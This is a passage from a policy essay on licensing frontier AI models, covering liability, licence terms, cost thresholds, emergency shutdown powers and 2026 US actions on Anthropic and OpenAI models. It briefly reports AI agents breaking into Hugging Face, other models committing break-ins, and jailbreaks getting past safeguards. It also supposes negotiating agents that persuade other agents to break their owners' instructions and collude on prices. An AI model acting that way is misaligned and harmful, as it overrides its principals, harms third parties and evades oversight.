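If a licensed model causes an unlisted harm, a court can make the developer pay. Nobody has to list the harm in advance because the court looks at damage that has already happened. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives developers a financial reason to look for dangers the regulator has not asked about.

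However, some forms of liability depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require victims in most design-defect cases to prove that the developer could have reduced "foreseeable risks" with a reasonable alternative design. If the negotiating agents persuaded a hospital's purchasing agent to give up its supply of a scarce medicine and patients suffered, the company might argue that nobody could have foreseen this. The examiner's record of the 60 negotiations would weaken that defence, so a licensing review could help victims even if the regulator had no power to act on what it found.

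Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that force other companies to cover a developer's costs, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. But because the new liability covers only catastrophes, the hospital might have to rely on older laws.

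Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's liability regime ambitious, but its rule on unintended actions might not cover the hospital case. The company built its agents to get good deals, so its lawyers could argue that it intended the result even if the method was a surprise. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the Act as a minimum that states can add to, so a state could pass a strict liability law. The Senate draft with the duty of care would instead override state AI laws.

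Another, narrower US proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The European Commission has withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability, but some members of the European Parliament want to revive the idea. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, connects the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the centrist parties are divided over the idea.

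A general promise of liability is hard for a court to apply. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal testing included liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this the part that would create consequences for developers who fail in their other duties, but notes that OpenAI stated it only as a single principle. Lawmakers would still have to decide who can sue, what they must prove and whether having a licence counts as a defence.

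A judge or jury would decide the hospital's case, perhaps years later, based on evidence of what happened. If a strict liability law covered the loss, the company could predict that it would have to pay, but not how much. If liability depended on whether the harm was foreseeable, the company also couldn't be sure whether it would have to pay.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In 1957 private insurers would not fully cover a major reactor accident, so Congress limited how much the nuclear industry would have to pay. TEPCO could not pay for the Fukushima disaster alone, and the Japanese government took control of the company in 2012. If an AI developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them too little reason to prevent the disaster, and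 most of the victims' losses would go unpaid.

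## How often to review the licence and the list

Suppose the regulator licenses the negotiating agents, with a limit on how often they may get other agents to break their owners' instructions. A year later, the company has connected the agents to its customers' bank accounts, which is a reason to review its licence. A start-up too small to need a licence is selling agents that are just as persuasive, which is a reason to review the trigger for needing one. Researchers have also noticed that agents from rival companies often settle on the same high price. That harm isn't on the list, which is a reason to review the list.

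The regulator may be able to reopen one company's licence within days, but changing the trigger or the list normally takes a formal rule or a new law.

### Licences with an end date

The first licence for an American nuclear reactor lasts up to 40 years, and each renewal lasts up to 20. Laboratories in the Federal Select Agent Program have to renew their registration at least every three years, and British fertility clinics usually renew their licences every four. An American certificate for an aircraft design lasts until the FAA suspends or revokes it or the holder gives it up. If the FAA learns of a fault in the meantime, it orders the aircraft's owners to fix it.

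An end date matters mainly because it puts the burden of proof back on the licence holder. Without one, the regulator has to find a reason to reopen the licence and defend that reason if the company objects. The effect is weaker in the United States, because a licence for a continuing activity stays in force past its end date if the holder applied for renewal on time and the agency hasn't yet decided. Unless an AI law changed that rule, a developer that applied on time could keep selling its model for as long as the agency took to decide.

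Four years would be far too long a licence term for a frontier model, and one year seems more reasonable. Even if the developer hasn't changed the weights, after a year users will have found new ways round the safeguards and built new tools for the model. At renewal, the examiners could skip most of the original application and repeat the attacks on the safeguards.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives text, includes something like a yearly licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every year. But the statement gives only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials learn nothing about safety from the renewal. Operating without a current statement costs $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of the $1 billion in AI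 spending that makes a developer "large".

### Reviews that an event sets off

A fixed term is poorly suited to catching sudden problems. If a fault appears at a random time during a one-year licence, the renewal will be six months away on average. A licence can therefore also require a review after events such as an incident, a jump in the model's abilities or a major change in how people use it.

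The July text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the government once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another law enforcement agency. But a company will be less willing to report an incident if it may lose its licence as a result. American aviation reduced this problem in 1976 with a confidential reporting system, under which pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could similarly punish companies much more severely for concealing an incident than for the incident itself.

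A jump in ability is harder to define. Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, the company would fully reassess a model after either a fourfold increase in "effective" computation, which takes better methods into account, or six months of accumulated improvements. The six-month limit covers gradual progress that never reaches the fourfold threshold.

The July text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition is close to circular, because a developer must know whether a change needs an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. Connecting the negotiating agents to bank accounts would probably count, but the company would be the first to decide.

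One solution is to approve some changes in advance. The EU's AI Act lets the maker of a high-risk system that keeps learning after release describe the expected changes in its first assessment, and those changes then don't require another assessment. The FDA approves similar plans for medical devices that use AI. A licence for the negotiating agents might allow up to 500 copies and deals of up to $1 million. The company could then go from 50 copies to 400 without asking, but would have to apply again before giving the agents access to a bank account.

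After an event, the regulator can suspend the licence to stop the activity while officials investigate, or revoke it. The July text would require officials to revoke a private verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, even if the verifier had done nothing wrong. The same principle would suit models. If researchers discovered that a test for biological weapons missed half the dangerous models, every developer that had passed would have to take a better test.

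### A threshold that goes out of date

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would generally cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). To be covered, a company would also need at least $500 million in yearly revenue from those systems. Suppose a dangerous ability costs $100 million to develop today, so only a few companies can afford it and the law covers all of them.

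Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that first cost $100 million would cost $7.7 million after one year and about $0.6 million after two. Thousands of firms could then afford it, and the law would not cover any of them.

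The calculation assumes that the cost of achieving a dangerous ability falls as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, that the trend continues, and that small firms can get the necessary data and methods. It also applies Epoch's rate to the cost of developing a model, although Epoch's example was the cost per question of running models on a science test. Development costs may fall more slowly. In a 2024 study, researchers at Epoch and elsewhere found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate. The slower rates assume that the price of computation stays the same.

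| Rate at which the cost falls | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | $100 million | $7.7 million | $0.6 million | $0.05 million |
| By half every eight months | $100 million | $35 million | $12.5 million | $4.4 million |
| By half every year | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |

Even at the slowest rate, after two years the threshold would be four times too high to catch the ability. A threshold in dollars goes out of date faster than one in operations, because cheaper chips lower the cost of a training run but not the number of operations in it.

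The pace can change between reviews too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. If officials had based a two-year review interval on the earlier period, each interval would now contain about as much progress as four years did then. The estimate covers one company and measures ability instead of cost, so it can't be applied directly to the figures in the table. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which suggests that a regulator without access to internal data might not notice that its reviews had become too infrequent.

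Repeatedly lowering the threshold soon becomes impractical. At $0.6 million, the regulator would have to examine university laboratories and thousands of small companies. At some point it has to accept that the ability will spread. A licence can still be useful if hospitals and suppliers of synthetic DNA use the years before that happens to strengthen their defences.

### Timetables in the laws and bills

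| Law or bill | Reviewing a model | Reviewing the trigger | Reviewing the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024, never enacted) | One review before release, with another if the developer asks after a refusal | Officials recommend changes to Congress at least every two years | Officials study unforeseen risks within three years, then at least every two; Congress decides |
| EU AI Act (as adopted in 2024) | Outside assessors' certificates for some high-risk systems last up to four or five years | The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold when necessary | The Commission considers changes every year, and reports on new areas by August 2028 and then every four years |
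| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text, since revised) | For the largest developers, a private verifier reports at least every six months | Officials review it at least every two years, but can only raise it | The Act fixes the list |

If Congress had passed S. 5616 on the day the senators introduced it, the office's first study of unforeseen risks would have been due in December 2027. The office could have reported sooner, but it would not have had to tell Congress by now about any harms the list missed in 2025 and 2026. After the first study, if new harms appeared at random times, the next report would come a year later on average, and Congress would then have to pass a law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* quotes Representative Trahan as saying that "Congress is struggling to keep up".

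The European Commission can act faster. It can add a high-risk use within the existing eight areas by itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. The yearly check also covers the banned practices, but changing those requires full EU legislation.

The July FRONTIER Act directs officials to consider advances in algorithms and hardware when they review the threshold, even though those advances are mostly reasons to lower it. The Act also requires a yearly review of the rules for developers' safety frameworks, so officials could update the precautions more often than the list of catastrophes those precautions address.

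Hashim and colleagues mention no review interval for the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. But at Epoch's rate, the cost of an ability would fall about 47-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures started, so a standard that officials wrote in the first month would need a review before it took effect.

Experience with pathogens suggests that requiring frequent reviews by law isn't enough to keep a list up to date. Since 2002, US law has required health officials to review the Select Agent Program's list at least every two years, but a review that began in 2020 didn't produce final rules until December 2024. When officials wanted to restrict viruses that combined parts of the original SARS virus and the one that causes Covid-19, they used a faster procedure. In November 2021 they added these viruses through a rule that took effect immediately, and invited comments afterwards.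 An AI regulator could likewise use a slow, regular review to remove old entries and a fast procedure to add urgent new ones.

### What a review cannot undo

If people can use a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access within minutes of losing its licence. But published weights can't be recalled, so a licence to publish them is in effect permanent. The regulator should therefore ask what people could do with the weights in two or three years, with better tools and cheaper training, and demand a wider margin of safety than for a model that can be withdrawn. It could also make the developer sell access for a year before applying to publish, since ordinary use might reveal dangers that the tests missed.

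Revoking a licence can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose 2,000 hospitals use scheduling software from various companies, all built on one licensed model. If the regulator revokes the licence, the hospitals can't book operations the next day. Officials who know this may hesitate to act even when the danger is serious. They could begin by barring new customers and giving existing ones a deadline for switching. A licence could also require hospitals and other essential services to keep a second system ready, though they would have to pay for it.

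Revoking a model's licence has no effect on a smaller model that another company has already trained on its answers. The smaller model would retain some of the original's abilities, and it may be below the threshold for needing its own licence.

### Emergency orders

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with dangers too urgent for a normal review. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut down the whole system. The Homeland Security Department could order them to take these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

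The bill also includes milder orders, such as slowing a model down, limiting access to it or suspending it. Officials might then be able to restrict the model's hacking abilities while leaving the hospitals' scheduling software running. After an incident, companies would have to keep the model's weights and activity records, which would give the next review better evidence.

An emergency power helps only if someone notices the emergency, and no federal agency foresaw the July break-in. Three departments would have had to confer before issuing an order, so it might have come too late to prevent the attack, but it could have shortened it, since the attack lasted for days. The requirement to have a working off switch would probably have mattered more than the government's right to order its use.

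Emergency orders can also replace ordinary regulation. Until the SAFE AI Act's safety standards took effect, the Commerce Secretary's halting orders would be the strongest tool available, and officials might use them for dangers that are serious but not immediate. The Commerce Department may already have done something similar. Lieu said it had used export-control law to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

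The July FRONTIER Act would limit such improvisation. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. Congress would receive a copy of each order, and developers could challenge the orders in the federal courts in Washington. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to a different department, so the two laws would be hard to reconcile if Congress passed both.

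### Keeping a changing list predictable

A list that keeps changing is much less useful to applicants. If a developer needs nine months to train and test a model, and officials revise the list every three months, the list will change three times before the developer applies for a licence.

Aviation regulators solve this by generally holding a company that applies to the FAA to certify a large new airliner to the standards in force on the day it applies, provided that it finishes within five years. Five years would be far too long for AI, and even in aviation, old rules can survive for too long. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a design from 1967 and let it keep an older cockpit warning system that would not have met the standards for a new design. The July FRONTIER Act would protect companies for a shorter time, because a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days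 after officials published it. An AI regulator could give applicants the same notice when it adds a harm to the list, except for urgent dangers.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verifiers, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He would rely on competing verifiers whom the government holds responsible for results. Verifiers could update their tests faster than Congress can amend a law, but a developer would then have to predict what its verifier will require next year, which may be no easier than predicting what a regulator will require.

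Lawmakers can also force themselves to reconsider a law by giving it an expiry date, known as a sunset clause. The federal draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would take a related approach, starting with an evaluation programme and giving the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, based on the programme's findings. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from MIRI, a group that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, notes that the recommendation could include licensing.

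A sunset clause is more dangerous for a list of harms than for an override of state laws. States regain their powers when the override lapses, but without the list, developers no longer have to control the harms on it. A federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists used a list of more than 300 dangerous chemicals. The programme expired in July 2023 because Congress didn't extend it in time, and inspectors lost their authority to enforce it.

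Expiry dates are safer for individual entries that officials add in a hurry. American drug officials can ban a new substance for two years, and extend the ban by a year, while they gather evidence for a permanent decision. An AI regulator could likewise add price-fixing by AI agents to the list for a year. Developers would know when the entry would expire, and officials would have to justify keeping it.

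Thresholds can change automatically instead. American companies have to notify the government of mergers above a certain value. A law from 2000 set that value at $50 million, and it has risen with the size of the economy to more than $126 million in 2025, so lawyers can roughly predict the next figure. A law could similarly lower an AI threshold each year in line with the measured fall in the cost of a given ability. But AI progress has no measure as settled as national income, which economists have tracked for decades. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once every model gets nearly full marks, so officials would have to keep choosing new ones, and each choice would change who needs a licence.

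## Who decides, and what licensing costs

S. 5616, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act all state publicly which harms count. In 2026 the US government began reviewing frontier models against a secret test. Officials say the reviews are voluntary and that no company needs permission to release a model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the reviews amount to licensing.

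### Claude Mythos and the June order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated flaws in software and work out how attackers could exploit them. The company said it had already found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the White House, after spending a year dismantling AI safety rules, then considered vetting every new model before release. The Commerce Department also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

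Officials disagreed about how far to go. The law firm King & Spalding cites a Politico report that a draft order in May allowed for a voluntary 90-day review. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that its section on these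 arrangements does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order in effect lists only one harm, hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not count as a covered model. The law firm Linklaters warned that developers may not know the threshold until officials tell them that a model has crossed it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, noted that because the process is classified, the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman.

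Representative Don Beyer thought the order was too weak. He complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, it required a licence before any foreigner could use the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreigners from other users, so it switched off both models for everyone.

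Nvidia had received the same kind of letter about its chips in 2022, but the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, which it said Amazon had raised and Anthropic had not responded to seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. As the company understood it, the jailbreak was a request for Fable to read a specific piece of software and fix its flaws,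 which it said GPT-5.5 and other public models could do without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. The British government's tests support this point about jailbreaks, since its institute got past the safeguards of every system it tried.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after they began.

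### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. At the government's request, it first released the model on 26 June to about 20 companies that officials had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal process because it "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. The company said it agreed because this seemed the fastest way to a wider release.

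CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

In early August the White House said it had finished the framework the June order called for, but would not publish it. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important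 technology.

Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. The text suggests that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

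On 3 December, officials and the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) added two deadlines. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

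### Is this licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets the model early, and influences when everyone else can have it. Companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that the president took this power without a law from Congress and uses it in secret.

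The administration can point to the order's text and to the fact that OpenAI agreed to a request. According to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not agree only out of fear.

For 18 days Anthropic clearly needed a licence, in the ordinary legal sense. The June order does not contradict this, because its disclaimer applies only to the voluntary framework and, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, does not mention export controls. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. No published rule prohibited it from releasing GPT-5.6 on schedule. But two weeks earlier a competitor had lost its best products within hours of receiving a letter, so OpenAI had reason to expect trouble if it refused. Nobody will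 know how voluntary the framework is until a company releases a covered model against the government's wishes.

### What a published list would have changed

A published list would not have prevented officials from acting on Fable. The list in S. 5616, for example, included hacking. But under that bill Anthropic would have known the test in advance, received reasons for any refusal and been able to appeal. However, the bill's baseline left out rivals' frontier models, so the company could not have used its argument that GPT-5.5 was just as good at finding flaws.

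The list matters most when an official has a reason that isn't on it. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. He also imagines officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democrats. He does not claim that either has happened, but such motives are easy to suspect because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" a few months before the export controls. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, says the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and what a company must do about it.

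If the law has a closed list of harms, a company refused a licence can ask a court which one the official relied on. If the test is secret, the company can't easily show that officials departed from it. A closed list therefore limits officials as well as applicants, and it limits officials more effectively than a catch-all clause does.

If the National Security Agency published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models on the answers, which is a good reason to keep part of the test secret. Exam boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not next year's questions. A licensing law could likewise make the list of harms, pass marks, deadlines and rights of appeal public while keeping the test questions secret.

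### Capture by the leading companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to suit themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, made this charge against Amodei's plan for frontier legislation in early December. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks had argued in September for disciplining AI companies through product liability, with no approval regime. Supporters of regulation can share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

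Airline licensing in the United States protected incumbents. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline and approved none. The board had to decide whether the public needed another airline, so existing airlines could argue that it did not. The officials who certified aircraft as safe did not have to consider that question. Licensing AI against a list of harms resembles aircraft certification in this respect. If the only question is whether a model helps people make weapons or attack computers, a competitor's lost profits are irrelevant.

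Capture could still affect what goes on the list. A company with good defences against biological misuse and a poor record on mental health would prefer a list that covers only biological misuse. Anthropic's confidential draft bill had a shorter list than California's law. The shorter list would have been easier for the company to comply with, but Anthropic may have thought a bill with fewer harms was more likely to pass.

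An informal process does not remove the danger either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the August framework first. Officials then reviewed a draft with more companies, including some smaller ones, as Forlini reported, but the public could not see it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation affected any decision about OpenAI's models, but a published procedure would at least let outsiders compare how officials treated a donor and a non-donor.

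### Barriers to new firms

Much of the cost of an application is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose the tests, specialists and lawyers for one licence cost $10 million. That would add 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI, and 20% to those of a start-up that spends $50 million. A high threshold for requiring a licence exempts most start-ups, which is one reason American bills set thresholds at 10^26 operations or large revenues. A start-up loses the exemption when it begins to compete with the leading developers.

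Medical devices offer some evidence on how large the barrier is and what lowers it. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to American regulators waited 34% longer for approval, about seven extra months, than the companies that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Regulators approved devices noticeably faster once they had published objective guidelines for that kind of device.

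This supports publishing a list with precise tests, since a start-up can follow written guidelines without years of getting to know the officials. It also suggests that the earliest AI applicants would wait longest, though most of them would be large companies that can afford the delay. The comparison is loose, because a device maker applies once for a product it may sell for a decade, while an AI developer would have to apply again within months.

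### Delay and lost benefits

Making customers wait for a review delays their access to useful models as well as dangerous ones. While the June controls lasted, hospitals and banks could not use Fable to look for flaws in their own systems. Axios reported that losing the models had also weakened American allies' cyber defences.

The delays in 2026 were short, at 18 days for Anthropic's models and 13 for the public release of GPT-5.6. If a new model is worth $20 billion a year more to its users than their current one, a 13-day wait costs about $0.7 billion, and the 90 days that S. 5616 allowed for a review would cost about $4.9 billion. If the model also has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster in its first year, the expected loss is $10 billion. A 13-day review would then pay for itself if it reduced that risk by about 7%, while a 90-day review would have to reduce it by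 about half.

The case for a long review depends on how much the extra weeks improve the result. A laboratory trial of uplift takes months and may be worth the wait, but leaving an application on a desk for another month adds nothing. The calculation leaves out the danger that customers avoid during the wait, and including it would make both reviews look somewhat better.

Officials also have a personal reason to delay. If they license a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved it, but if they hold back a model that would have found the flaw in a hospital's network, the hospital will never find out. A deadline reduces this bias. A closed list does too, because an official without evidence of a listed harm has no grounds for further delay.

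### Too few experts

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere examined whether the US government could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They had serious doubts about whether the technical methods existed and whether agencies had the people to use them. A licensing agency needs a standard for a safe model, and researchers had not agreed on one. It also needs staff who can tell whether a model meets the standard. Under 1% of new AI PhDs in North America were taking government jobs at the time, while roughly two-thirds went to industry.

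The review of GPT-5.6 suggests that examiners still depend on developers' expertise. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while CAISI tested the model, and they stayed to answer officials' questions. This was sensible, since the people who built a model know it best. But an examiner who needs the applicant's help to interpret results is in a weak position to refuse the licence.

Fees are one remedy. The HFEA gets most of its income from the clinics it licenses. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency hired hundreds more reviewers and worked much faster. Critics have complained ever since that the FDA depends too much on the companies' money. The sums needed for an AI regulator would be small. Charging $5 million for each of 20 applications a year would raise $100 million, twice the budget that S. 5616 authorised. Civil service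 pay limits may be a harder problem than the budget, because they would stop an agency from matching AI companies' pay even if it had the money. Private verifiers avoid the pay limits but have a conflict of interest.

The doubts that Guha and colleagues raised are weaker for weapons and cyberattacks, since the government already employs experts on both.

### Open weights and foreign models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have opposed licensing since 2023, when they argued that it was neither feasible nor effective. Training costs keep falling, they wrote, so more people can build a given model, and licensing would mainly concentrate the industry in a few companies. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* classes licensing as a "nonproliferation" policy, one that tries to limit who can get powerful AI. They think such policies are hard to enforce and leave society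 fragile, because it would be unprepared if even one model leaked. They would focus instead on resilience, such as better defences in the places where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

The events of June gave them some support. Switching off Fable did not affect GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, or models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. An American licensing law could cover foreign companies that sell in the United States, as the EU's AI Act covers American companies that sell in Europe. It could also cover American firms that host a foreign model for their customers. But it could not stop people from downloading weights that a Chinese company had published, and criminals would not apply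 for a licence to use them.

One reply is that even a temporary delay is valuable. If foreign open-weight models are a year behind the American frontier, licensing the frontier gives hospitals and software companies up to a year to repair the flaws that the next open model will find, provided they use the time. This answers the objection only for harms that people can defend against. A software company can often write a patch in days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone, so resilience alone looks inadequate for pathogens. Licensing also doesn't reduce the danger from a foreign developer that has caught up. To reduce that danger, the United States would need an agreement with China or some control over the chips.

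Licensing and resilience can also be combined, and both were in use in 2026. The same order that set up the reviews directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend their systems.

### Free speech and administrative law

In the United States, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a "prior restraint", which courts nearly always strike down. Courts have not settled whether AI models are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

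The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him. They held that the program's source code was speech, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm time limits and did not let applicants go to court. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding. It might not have covered model weights anyway, since people don't read a model's billions of weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code.

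All three of the judges' complaints would apply to a secret review with no deadline. A licence with a published list, a deadline and a right of appeal would be much easier to defend, but the burden of proof could still be a problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected. If courts treated models like films, a law that made developers prove their models safe might fail. A licence for data centres, which Smith included in his 2024 scheme, should raise fewer of these problems because it regulates machines.

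Administrative law also limits how far officials can stretch the list. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. An agency that stretched "cyber risks" to cover market crashes could easily lose in court, and a broad catch-all clause would be open to the same challenge. Lawmakers who want an amendable list would be wise to say explicitly that officials may add harms, and on what grounds.

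The June controls show how much the choice of law matters. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown found some support for this argument in a bill before Congress that would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department does not yet have it. But the export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review. The controls ended on 30 June, so judges may never decide whether they were lawful. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, provided they disclose the restriction, courts can review it and Congress can overrule it.

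### What the public wants

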